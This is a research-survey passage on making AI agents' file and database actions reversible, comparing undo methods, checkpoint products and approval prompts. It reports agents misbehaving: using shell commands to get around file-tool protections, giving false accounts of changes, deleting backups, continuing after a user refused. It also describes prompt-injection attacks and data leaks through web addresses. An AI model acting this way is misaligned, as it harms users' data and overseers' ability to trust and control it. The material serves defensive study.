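Preparation can change an action's class. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, editing a private file without a saved copy was R4, but the same edit was R1 once the harness had confirmed it had a copy. If the copy failed, the edit went back to R4 and didn't run. A backup can't lower the class of a disclosure, because it can't make recipients forget what they have read.

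The 115 irreversible tools make up about a fifth of the registry and 57% of the 203 tools outside R0. These figures are counts of available tools, not of how often agents use them. For example, an agent tidying a folder might read file names hundreds of times and delete something once.

### Is a sent email irreversible?

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar scheme with four classes but treats a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can later delete the message.

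Whether a follow-up correction can undo a sent email depends on what was wrong with the email. A correction works well for a wrong meeting time, as long as the recipient reads it before setting off, but does very little if the email had everyone's salaries attached. When labelling an undo button, I think it is safer to class sent emails as irreversible, because a user who reads "undo" may expect the recipient never to have seen the message.

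The option to send a correction is still worth offering, although it compensates for the mistake rather than undoing it. Dix, Finlay and colleagues call this kind of repair "forward error recovery" in *Human-Computer Interaction*. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a manager at the security company Rubrik cites bank transfers as another action that is difficult to undo.

Zhai and colleagues argue that a more capable model doesn't remove this limit, since even the best planner can't unsend an email. It might make fewer mistakes, but how hard a mistake is to repair depends on the action. Developers can make repair easier by building tools whose actions can be undone, or by having agents leave irreversible steps until last. A file agent could move everything first and delete the duplicates only after the user has looked at the result.

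Few developers seem to have built tools for undoing agents' actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls rollback the rarest of the capabilities it examined and finds rollback of outside effects even rarer.

### How reliable are the ratings?

MCP lets toolmakers label their tools, for example as "read-only" or "destructive". Waghmare and Sufi found labels for 481 tools, converted them into their own classes, and compared the results with their registry. The two differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. The toolmakers' labels were stricter for 85 of these and more lenient for 33.

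MCP has no label for "compensable", so mismatches were unavoidable for all 13 R2 tools in the comparison. The more worrying mismatches are the ten tools that Waghmare and Sufi rated irreversible but whose labels implied no effect. If the registry is right about these tools, a harness that trusted their labels would let an agent use them freely.

But the registry's ratings may be wrong. They are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi prepared with AI assistance, and Sufi did the only completed review. He looked at 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. He gave only 75 tools the same class as the registry did, and put 67 in a higher class and six in a lower one.

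This 51% match probably makes the registry look worse than it is, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool, and those were often in dispute. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would raise the match to about 74%.

However, Sufi agreed with the restorable (R1) rating for only one of 31 tools and moved the other 30 to higher classes. A harness would let an agent use tools rated R1 without asking, on the grounds that the user can always undo their effects. Some of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might notice a change. Incidental notifications, such as an automatic message to colleagues about an edited document, don't count under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, but a reviewer who counts them will choose a higher class.

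Their experiments also showed an exception to one R1 rating. The documented undo command restored everything they measured after an ordinary save in Git. But when the save completed a merge of two lines of work, the command restored the files but not Git's record that a merge had been in progress.

Whether an action can be undone can also depend on the program in which the agent acts. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web form, closed the tab without saving, and reopened it with the browser's own restore function. Plain text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. They tested the browsers by different methods, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, closing a tab doesn't have one fixed class, which matters because agents that fill in forms close many tabs.

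### When someone has edited the file since

Suppose an agent rewrites the introduction of a report on Monday, and a colleague adds a paragraph at the end on Tuesday. On Wednesday the user decides the new introduction is bad and presses undo. The harness saved a copy of the report before Monday's rewrite, so it can restore the old introduction. But restoring the whole file from that copy would also delete the colleague's paragraph.

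Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways to handle this:

- **Restore the whole snapshot:** put the saved copy back whatever has happened since.
- **Restore only if unchanged:** check whether the file is still as the agent left it, and do nothing if it isn't.
- **Merge:** compare the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, then remove the agent's edit and keep later ones. If the edits overlap, do nothing.

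They ran each method in four situations, with four versions of a text file that differed in their characters and line endings, which makes 48 trials. All four versions gave the same result every time:

| After the agent's edit | Whole snapshot | Only if unchanged | Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Someone edits another paragraph | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later work |
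| Someone edits the same line | Erases the later work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

In the fourth situation, the harness couldn't save a copy, so the edit never ran and there was nothing to undo.

The merge worked best because it was the only method that fixed the report without harming the colleague's work. Checking for changes is cruder but also safe, and it may be the only option for a photo, which has no paragraphs to merge. Both methods sometimes leave the agent's mistake in place, so the user has to fix it by hand, but nothing more is lost.

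The 48 trials effectively tested only 12 combinations of situation and method, because the four file versions behaved identically, and most of the results were predictable from how the methods work. The trials don't show how often people's edits overlap in practice. They also don't cover a colleague or agent who is still writing while the undo runs, because each later edit was complete before the undo began.

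The same problem occurs outside text files. In one database test, an agent created a table, and someone then added a row to it. Undoing the agent's action deleted the table along with the new row. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so a test that checked only for that match would have counted the undo as a success.

In a Git test, undo failed in a different way, by reversing the wrong person's action. The agent saved a version, a colleague saved another on top of it, and the researchers then ran a command that undoes the most recent save. This removed the colleague's version from the history, though the colleague's file was still on disk, and left the agent's version in place. Checking that the agent's version was still the latest prevented this.

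### Linear and selective undo

In the Git test, "undo" meant "reverse the latest action", as it does in most programs. *Selective Undo Support for Painting Applications* (Myers, Lai and colleagues, 2015) calls this linear undo. The program reverses actions one at a time, starting with the newest, so undoing an old mistake also undoes everything done since. Selective undo reverses only the actions the user picks.

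Linear undo can still waste far less work than starting again. Zhai and colleagues tested a method for users who change their minds while an agent is working. It finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and can't be exactly reversed, goes back to just before that action, and continues from there. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the results were about as good as those from restarting completely, with 14.6 times fewer wasted steps. But the method also reverses good work done after the conflicting action.

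Myers and colleagues asked nine regular Photoshop users about selective undo. Six expected it to be useful frequently or almost every day. The other three thought they might not need it because they already kept parts of a picture on separate layers or often saved copies. These users were artists and designers, but people recovering from an agent's mistakes have a similar need. Someone who discovers on Friday that an agent misfiled invoices on Monday won't want to reverse a whole week's work.

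The problem became pressing when several people began to edit one document at once. Abowd and Dix (1992), in *Giving undo attention*, studied undo in shared editors and came to regard it as a user's intention to support rather than a command to implement. If Alison makes a change, Brian makes another and Alison then presses undo, she probably wants to reverse her own change, but a linear undo would reverse Brian's. Dix (1995), in *Moving Between Contexts*, notes that a person working alone has the same problem after noticing that the earlier of two actions was wrong.

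Abowd and Dix worked out when selective undo has a clear meaning. Let *s* be the state at the start, *a* the action to undo and *b* a later action. Write *a*(*s*) for the state after doing *a*. The two actions commute if their order makes no difference:

*b*(*a*(*s*)) = *a*(*b*(*s*))

If two actions *a* and *b* commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order, the system can treat *a* as the last action and reverse it in the ordinary way, leaving *b* in place. They only have to commute from the state the user started from, not from every possible state. Moving a photo and renaming a letter commute, but creating a file and then editing it do not, because a file can't be edited before it exists.

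### Why an early step can be stuck

Here is a case in which the first of three steps can't be undone while the third stands:

1. The agent renames "budget.xlsx" to "budget-2025.xlsx".
2. The agent moves 40 receipts into a new folder.
3. The user saves a new spreadsheet as "budget.xlsx", where the old one used to be.

The user can reverse the move at any time, since it doesn't affect either spreadsheet. But to reverse the rename, the harness would have to give the old spreadsheet a name that the new one is already using, and a folder can't hold two files with the same name. Depending on the command, the attempt will either fail or replace the new spreadsheet with the old one.

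The two main designs for selective undo are reversing an action now and rerunning the history without it. Either could destroy a spreadsheet if an agent renames "budget.xlsx" and the user then saves a new spreadsheet under that name. Reversing the rename could replace the new spreadsheet with the old one. If the history were rerun without the rename, the old spreadsheet would still be called "budget.xlsx" when the user saved the new one, so the new one would replace it.

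Myers and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tested a painting program that lets users remove an earlier action and then reruns the later ones. Suppose a user paints a shirt, fills it with a new color, and later removes the shirt from the history. When the program repeats the fill, there is no shirt to contain it, so the color usually spreads over the whole background. This kind of result surprised all eight people who tried the program, and none of them wanted it.

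The system could reasonably refuse the undo and explain why, or offer to undo the user's save as well, which would remove the new budget. Myers and colleagues also suggest letting the user change the conflicting action. Here that would mean renaming one of the spreadsheets, for example to "budget (restored).xlsx". This doesn't restore the original state exactly, but it keeps both files, which is probably what the user cares about.

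Ignoring such conflicts can produce a state that never existed. *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems* (Prakash and Knister, 1994) gives the example of a circle with a radius of 6. One action doubles the radius to 12, and the next sets it to 4. If the user undoes the doubling and the program halves the current radius, the result is 2, a radius the circle never had. Their system detects when a later action depends on an earlier one, and doesn't allow the earlier one to be undone until the later one has been.

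### How much to save for selective undo

A snapshot can cover a whole disk, one folder or a single file, and its scope affects how well selective undo works. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain et al., 2026) tested this with changes that agents make to their own harness, such as its settings and list of tools. In each of 300 tasks, the undo had to remove an earlier change while keeping a later one. In one version of the test, the two changes were in different parts of the harness. In the other, they affected different items in the same part, such as two entries in one list.

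| Method | Changes in different parts | Changes in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot of everything | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Snapshot of only what the earlier change touched | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo, with recovery steps written by a model | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The zeros were certain from the start, because restoring a full backup always erases every change made since the backup. They still matter for anyone who relies on a full backup to undo an agent's work.

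The smaller snapshots worked every time when the changes were in different parts of the harness, but only about half the time when they were in the same part. EvoUndo, which uses a model to work out how to reverse a change, never succeeded where the smaller snapshots had failed, so it couldn't replace keeping a copy of what was changed. The tests used data that is easy to copy and didn't involve anyone's personal files. The results suggest that a file agent should save each file separately rather than the whole folder, so that undoing a bad edit to one file doesn't affect the others. Saving files separately doesn't resolve the conflict when the agent and the user have both edited the same spreadsheet.

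No method removes all of these conflicts. Dix writes in *Undo and History* that his formal work on undo for several users confirmed that "some nasty cases will always remain". He suggests that designers concentrate on helping users undo actions themselves.

Selective undo is still rare in commercial software. Myers (2026), in *Intelligent Interaction Techniques (IIxT)*, blames clunky interfaces and proposes that users describe what to reverse, for example the formatting changes but not the text edits. That would be far easier than picking through a list of 300 file moves. It is still a proposal, and a model could misinterpret the description and reverse the wrong changes. Users would therefore need to see which files an undo will affect before it runs.

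## How do tools record an agent's work so that it can be reversed?

Tools save the information needed to undo an agent's work in four main ways. They can log each file operation, record a whole folder in a hidden Git repository, hold the agent's changes in a separate layer until the user accepts them, or take a snapshot of the entire environment. These methods differ mainly in how much of the computer they cover. Two widely used products, Claude Code and VS Code, still can't undo changes an agent makes by running shell commands.

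### A log of file operations

OpenDev, the open-source agent that Bui describes, combines a log with a hidden Git repository. When the agent creates, modifies or deletes a file with one of its file tools, the harness logs the type of operation, the file's path, the time, an identifier and the file's old contents. OpenDev keeps these records in memory and also tries to write them to disk, but the agent keeps working if the write fails.

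To undo, OpenDev takes the newest record off the list and reverses the change it describes. It deletes a file the agent created, restores the old contents of a file the agent modified, or uses the saved copy to recreate a file the agent deleted.

A log takes little storage because it copies only the files that the agent touches. But OpenDev's undo works mainly from a list in memory that holds only the latest 50 operations. If an agent edits 300 files, the list no longer covers the first 250. Bui writes that users rarely need to undo more than about a dozen operations. That may be true of programmers correcting a bad edit, but someone who dislikes how an agent reorganized a photo collection will want to reverse all of it.

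### Why the log misses a deletion by shell command

The harness contains the code for its own file tools, so that code can save a copy of a file before changing it. For a shell command, the harness passes a line of text to the shell, which starts another program, such as "rm". That program asks the operating system to remove the file. None of the harness's code runs at the moment of deletion, so the log gets no record of the deletion and no copy of the file.

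A harness can try to spot commands that can destroy data and take a snapshot before they run. Hermes Agent, from the AI company Nous Research, does this for "rm", "mv" and about a dozen others. But it takes at most one snapshot per folder in each turn, so it can't restore a file that the agent creates after the snapshot and deletes in the same turn.

A list of commands will also have gaps. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can delete a file in many ways, including with "unlink", with "find -delete" or from inside a Python script. The text of a command that runs a script may not show that the script deletes files.

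They studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from the software site GitHub. In 77 of them, a shell command got around a protection that applied only to the harness's own file tools. The researchers looked more closely at the 207 reports that described actual harm or a demonstrated attack:

| Question | Findings, where the report gave an answer |
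|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote over or corrupted files 44%, deleted them 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
| Where was the harm? | 42% of reports involved harm outside the project folder |
| How did the agent respond? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, apologized 21%, gave a false account 11% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, not fully 40% |

As with other incident collections, these shares don't show how often agents damage files. An AI agent did much of the labeling, but the researchers first labeled 100 reports by hand and reviewed its output. Still, the agents in most of the reported cases were silent, which is a good reason not to rely on their accounts of what they changed.

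### A hidden Git repository

Git can record the state of a whole folder regardless of which program changed it. OpenDev keeps a Git repository of its own, separate from any that the user has, and uses it as follows:

1. At every step in which the agent changes files, OpenDev records the project folder in the hidden repository and saves an identifier for that state.
2. When the user types "/undo", OpenDev compares the folder as it is now with the saved state.
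3. It makes a list of the files that differ.
4. It writes the saved version of each of those files back into the folder.

If the agent corrects a spreadsheet with its editing tool and then deletes a folder of old invoices with "rm", the log contains only the spreadsheet edit. The hidden repository also contains the invoices if OpenDev recorded the folder before the deletion.

This method can't restore every file, although Bui credits it with "perfect file-level restoration". OpenDev's hidden repository leaves out files on the project's ignore list, which tells Git what to skip. Zhong and colleagues note that these are often sensitive or large files. A similar feature in Docker's *Snapshots* skips newly added files above 2 MiB, which would exclude many phone photos. It also covers only the agent's working folder, so it would miss damage elsewhere on the disk.

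This method takes more work than keeping a log because Git has to scan the folder for changes, then process and store every changed file. That takes longer when the files are larger or there are more of them. OpenDev also clears out old data on a seven-day rule, so an undo may not reach much further back than a week. Because the hidden repository is in the user's home folder, an agent that wipes that folder could destroy the saved versions too.

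### What a rewind leaves untouched

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, give an unusually precise account of where this kind of coverage ends. Their system lets an agent that is stuck return to an earlier point and try again. It saves the workspace, the folder where the agent does its job, in a hidden Git repository around every model reply and tool call. A rewind puts back changed and deleted files and removes any that the agent has added since. It treats other things differently:

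| Item | After a rewind |
|---|---|
| Files with passwords and other secrets | Stay as the agent left them |
| Caches and build folders | Gone, because the rewind deletes them |
| Network requests and calls to outside services | Their effects remain |
| Programs running outside the workspace | Keep their current state |
| Git history in the workspace's top folder | Keeps the agent's saved versions and any rewriting |
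| Empty folders | Not restored |
| File permissions, except whether a file can run as a program | Not restored |

Some of these gaps could surprise someone whose files an agent has tidied. If the agent deleted an empty folder that the user had set up for next year's invoices, a rewind wouldn't restore it. If the agent made a private file readable by everyone on the computer, it would stay that way after a rewind.

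Within those limits, rewinding helped agents finish their work. On 82 long engineering tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded 87.8% of the time with AgentRewind, 78.0% when it started over with notes from earlier attempts, and 62.2% when it carried on without rewinding or restarting. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 51.2% of the time with AgentRewind and 43.1% when it started over, a difference that could be due to chance. In these tests, the agent got feedback from an automatic checker on which requirement it had failed. An agent gets no comparable feedback when it files a photo in the wrong folder, so these gains may not carry over to everyday file work.

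### A layer that holds changes until the user accepts them

Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that keeps an agent's changes away from the real files until the user approves them. The file system is the part of the operating system that carries out every request to read or change a file. YoloFS sits between the agent and the ordinary file system:

1. When the agent edits a file, YoloFS copies it to a separate store and changes only the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent but leaves the original on the disk.
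2. The agent's later commands work with the changed version, as if the edits and deletions were real.
3. After each command, YoloFS saves a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files that changed. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot.
4. At the end, the user reviews all the changes and either commits them to the real files or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

YoloFS works at the file system level, so it captures a deletion whether the agent uses an editing tool, "rm" or a Python script. It covers the whole disk, not just the project folder. It also asks the user before the agent opens certain files, because reading a password can't be undone.

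The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly damaged files. In one, a linting tool, which is supposed to check code for mistakes, deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code ran the damaging command in ten tasks and asked the user first in the other. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the linting task, it saw the list of changes, reasoned that "this seems unusual for a linting tool", and reversed them.

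In the remaining three tasks, the agent treated the damage as part of the task. One script copied a project's source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and Claude Code treated this as normal behavior. YoloFS still held the changes back, so a user could have rejected them. But the researchers used an automated driver in place of human users, so we don't know whether people would have noticed the damage. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made odd changes much easier to spot than they would be in a list of 3,000 changed files.

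On 112 simple file tasks, such as copying or moving one file, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. The user had to respond 0.4 times per task on average, compared with 0.9 without YoloFS.

YoloFS adds little delay. It read and wrote a large file at almost the same speed as an ordinary Linux file system. In a longer test on the Linux source code, committing more than 100,000 files added 3.5 seconds. YoloFS also records a move without copying the file, which would save a lot of copying when an agent sorts a folder of videos. OverlayFS, an older layered file system, generally copies the whole file when a program renames it.

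YoloFS largely stops protecting the user after the commit, when it applies the agent's deletions to the real disk. Someone who notices a mistake the next day needs a separate backup. YoloFS also runs only on Linux, which rules it out for most offices, and it can't stop an email from being sent.

*Cordon* (2026) describes a similar system for the agent's tools. It keeps local changes in a separate view until they pass, and discards that view if the work fails or times out. When a tool tries to change something that Cordon can't restore, Cordon either blocks the action or records that it can't be undone. An undo button could use that record to warn the user about what it can't reverse.

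### A snapshot of the whole environment

Restoring files may not be enough if a program is still running or a remote database has changed. Suppose an agent corrects customer records in an online database and writes a report of the changes. If an undo removes only the report, the changes stay in the database but nobody can look up what they were. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to reverse the report and the database changes together.

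Planarian runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. To take a snapshot, it freezes the programs in the sandbox, saves their memory and files, records which remote requests the agent has made so far, and lets the programs continue. After the first snapshot, it normally saves only what has changed.

Planarian handles the database through a proxy, a program that passes requests between the agent and the database. If the agent changes the prices of 40 products, the proxy first saves the 40 old rows, then makes the change and records which rows it affected. To return to an earlier point, Planarian stops the sandbox, reverses the database changes from newest to oldest, and restores the saved files and programs. The database reversals are compensating actions because Planarian doesn't restore the database from a snapshot.

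Planarian's prototype can compensate only for changes to SQL databases, a common type. The proxy refuses any request it can't reverse, which is safe but would stop an agent from sending an email through it. Planarian also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, so the problem of later edits could recur in a shared customer database. It protects only files inside the sandbox, so a user's own documents would have to be there to be protected.

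Guo and colleagues report that Planarian improves the quality of agents' work by up to 15 times, based on scores in a Mario game where the agent could return to an earlier point after losing and try a different move. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, the agent's scores were 1.4 times as high as without Planarian. Undo doesn't explain the whole gain, because taking snapshots without using them also raised scores somewhat, possibly by changing the games' timing.

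Planarian added about 1% to the time for nine system-administration tasks and 3% for 50 database tasks. On 16 software-building tasks it added less than 3%, while a method that saved everything each time added 59%. Planarian keeps the delay short partly by taking snapshots while the agent waits for the model's reply. The researchers measured the delay by replaying recorded tool calls.

Saving the whole environment is worthwhile for some tasks but not others. *Returning to Development States* (2026) reports a test in which new agents took over a partly finished task that depended on a database. Agents that started from a full snapshot finished the task in four of five runs. Agents that started with only the code changes saved in Git failed all five, because Git hadn't saved the database. This was a single task, and saving just the changed files was often enough on tasks that Git could easily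 reconstruct.

### Restore features in four products

Claude Code, Gemini CLI (Google's agent for the terminal), Cursor and VS Code (Microsoft's code editor) all let users return to an earlier state, usually through a feature called "checkpoints". The comparison below draws on documentation from Anthropic, Google (*Checkpointing*), Microsoft (*Review and revert agent changes*) and Cursor, and on replies in two threads on Cursor's forum, *Cursor 3* and *Checkpoint storage question*.

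| | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | Cursor | VS Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On by default? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, in supported sessions |
| What it saves | Files that the agent changes with its file tools | All files in the project | Files that the agent modifies | Affected files in the workspace |
| When | At each user prompt | When the user approves a file edit | At each prompt that leads to code changes | Before each request |
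| For how long | The latest 100 snapshots, until about 30 days after the session's last one | No period given | Until the user deletes the chat, or an automatic cleanup | No period given |
| Shell commands | Not covered | Not addressed | Unclear | Not reversed |
| Files and conversation | Together or separately | Together | Apparently together | Together, though some sessions can undo edits alone |

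Gemini CLI records the whole project, so restoring a snapshot should also reverse any damage shell commands have done since it was taken. But Google gives file edits as its examples of what triggers a snapshot, so there may be no snapshot yet if the agent's first action is to delete files with "rm". The snapshots also depend on Git. Tabnine, which makes an agent with a similar feature, warns that if Git isn't installed, the feature fails silently and saves nothing. A user might learn this only when trying to restore a file.

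Restoring files in Claude Code doesn't normally reverse changes made by shell commands. But according to Anthropic's developer documentation, a restore can reverse a shell command's change to a file if an editing tool had also modified that file in the main conversation. The harness already has a copy in that case. Claude Code skips files that are links to other files and reports how many it skipped.

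If a tool restores the files but doesn't rewind the conversation, the conversation still describes edits that no longer exist, and the model may build on them. Rewinding only the conversation leaves the model with no record of changes that are still on the disk. Planarian restores the files, keeps the conversation, and adds a note about what it restored. AgentRewind rewinds both, but adds a summary of the failed attempt so that the agent is less likely to repeat it.

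A restore can also appear to work when it hasn't. In the forum thread *Chat Checkpoints don't revert code properly*, about Cursor version 2.5.25, a reply acknowledges a bug in which the chat looks reverted but the files stay modified. An undo control should therefore check the files on disk before it reports success.

Undoing shell commands can also undo the user's own work. GitHub warns that a rewind in Copilot CLI, its terminal agent, restores the entire workspace. This reverses the effects of shell commands, but also discards any edits the user has made since the snapshot and deletes new files. Claude Code's narrower method mostly leaves the user's edits alone, but doesn't reverse changes made by shell commands. YoloFS runs only the agent's commands through its layer, so it can cover shell commands while largely avoiding recording the user's edits as the agent's.

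Some products save more than files. According to *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, Replit's snapshots include connected databases, which would help with a loss like the one Replit's agent caused in July 2025.

### What an office worker has

If an agent has no restore feature, its user has to rely on the computer's ordinary safeguards, such as the recycle bin. The recycle bin generally doesn't keep files deleted from the command line, and it can't reverse moves or edits.

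File History, a backup feature in Windows, copies files from personal folders such as Documents and Pictures. By default, it copies changed files every hour, regardless of which program changed them, so it can recover a file that an agent deleted with a command. However, the user has to turn it on beforehand and provide a second drive or network location. It may also miss a file that someone creates and an agent deletes between two hourly copies. Time Machine on the Mac works similarly.

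Cloud storage such as OneDrive or Google Drive keeps earlier versions of files and has an online bin. When an agent deletes a synced file with a shell command, the file skips the computer's recycle bin but normally goes to the online one, because the sync program syncs this deletion like any other. OneDrive keeps deleted files for 30 days in personal accounts. Microsoft 365 subscribers can also restore their whole OneDrive to an earlier point in the past 30 days. This restore feature is the closest many office workers have to a global undo, but it also reverses every other change made to their OneDrive since that point.

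None of these features groups an agent's changes into one job, so a user who wants to reverse 300 file moves but keep an afternoon's writing may have to sort through the files by hand. An agent with broad access could also delete a backup on a connected drive, much as the agent at PocketOS deleted the company's attached backups. The safest simple precaution before a large tidy-up is to copy the folder to an external drive and then unplug the drive.

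## Do approval prompts and step-by-step steering protect users better?

The main alternative to stop and undo is an agent that asks before it acts. If the user refuses a deletion, there is nothing to restore and no need to react within two seconds. Refusal can also prevent harm that undo can't reverse, such as the leak of a private spreadsheet. In tests, though, people approve many of the harmful actions they are asked about. Steering an agent step by step makes people feel more in control, but in one small study it barely improved the finished work.

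### What an automatic guard would ask about

An approval prompt can help only if it appears before the harmful action. Waghmare and Sufi checked this with 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks, all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. In 1,209 runs nobody was attacking the agent. In the other 949, an attacker had planted instructions in material the agent might read. The researchers went through the recordings and counted how often different rules would have made the harness ask the user:

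| Rule | Questions in the 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions it would have asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Ask about writes but not reads | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| Session guard | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |
| Session guard, with web reading treated as ordinary reading | 1,891 | 18 of 29 |

The attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could tie 29 of those successes to a particular action.

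Once the agent has read any data, the session guard requires the user's approval before every call that could carry data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes opening a web page, because the agent sends the page's address to someone else's server, and the address can contain text. For example, an agent that has read a bank statement could reveal the account number to the server's owner by requesting a page whose address includes it. A rule that requires approval only for writes would allow this request. All 11 of the extra attack actions depend on treating web reading as a possible leak, so the guard's perfect score is little evidence of how it would handle other kinds of attack.

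The replay also didn't involve any users. It counted an attack action as covered if the guard would have prompted for approval, whether or not a user would have approved the action. The recording then continued, although a real refusal could have changed what the agent did next.

The guard would have asked about roughly one in five calls in the harmless runs. Of the 770 harmless runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a question. Saving copies of files before the agent changed them removed one of the 1,904 questions, because the runs contained only 59 calls that added text to a file, and few of those qualified. Tidying a folder mostly involves changing files, so saving copies could spare the user far more questions there.

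### Would users say no?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of how people respond to approval prompts. An outside research firm had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks with Claude Code. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

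Anthropic published these figures to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working in a test environment, and they might well be more careful when their own files are at risk. But if users had refused at the same rate in Waghmare and Sufi's replay, the guard's 29 questions would have prevented only about four of the attacks.

People did better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, which tested 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. It probably helped that the prompts described each action in plain language and that the whole study took about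 11 minutes. Even so, 12 of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet that nobody had asked it to delete.

Another 35 participants first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. They blocked only about 40% of such actions overall, although they saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18. Fewer prompts evidently don't guarantee more careful answers. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison.

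Refusing a request may not stop an agent from doing what the user refused. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One interviewee had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Similarly, if a user refuses an "rm" command, the agent may delete the same files with a script. The harness therefore has to turn a refusal into a limit on the result, such as "delete nothing in this folder", rather than just block one command.

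### How prompts become routine

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people face prompts all day and stop paying close attention to them. Most requests are harmless, so reading each one carefully takes time but rarely changes the decision. People start to approve requests that look familiar, and a dangerous request appears in the same box with the same buttons as the harmless ones.

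Testers in Anthropic's study refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6% approved them by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster.

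Many people eventually turn approval prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses them. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that automatic approval contributed to the misuse in 80 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt was uninformative because it showed a command but not its effect on files.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising agents also wears down the skills that supervision requires. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is when something goes wrong. Someone who hasn't filed their own documents for a year may no longer know the folders well enough to notice that one is missing.

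They also warn of a feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, tired users will reward plans that are easy to skim. This is an untested prediction from a position paper. Their suggested remedies include having people review related changes together, asking for explicit verification only before consequential steps, and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Planted errors may suit an accounts department, but few people would want them in personal files such as family photos.

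### What a better prompt can do

A clearer approval prompt helps, especially when the harm comes from a combination of steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv" and later asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so a prompt that shows only the last step gives the user no reason to refuse.

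They divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the prompt. Each person judged six harmless and six unsafe requests:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
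| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, with an estimated 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the plain log, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more.

Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than users would meet in ordinary use, which probably kept the volunteers alert. The better prompts also took about twice as long to answer, so they have to be rare. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests would take 55 minutes, and many users could tidy the folder themselves in that time.

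### Watching an agent narrows attention

Some products let users watch the agent and step in when they see a problem. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 22 people and 16 tasks on websites containing dark patterns (designs that push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make). Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on the other eight.

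The supervisors focused on what the agent was doing and paid less attention to the rest of the page. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight people described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and 13 had to guess why it had made a choice. Someone watching an agent sort photos might check each picture it moves and overlook a folder it has skipped.

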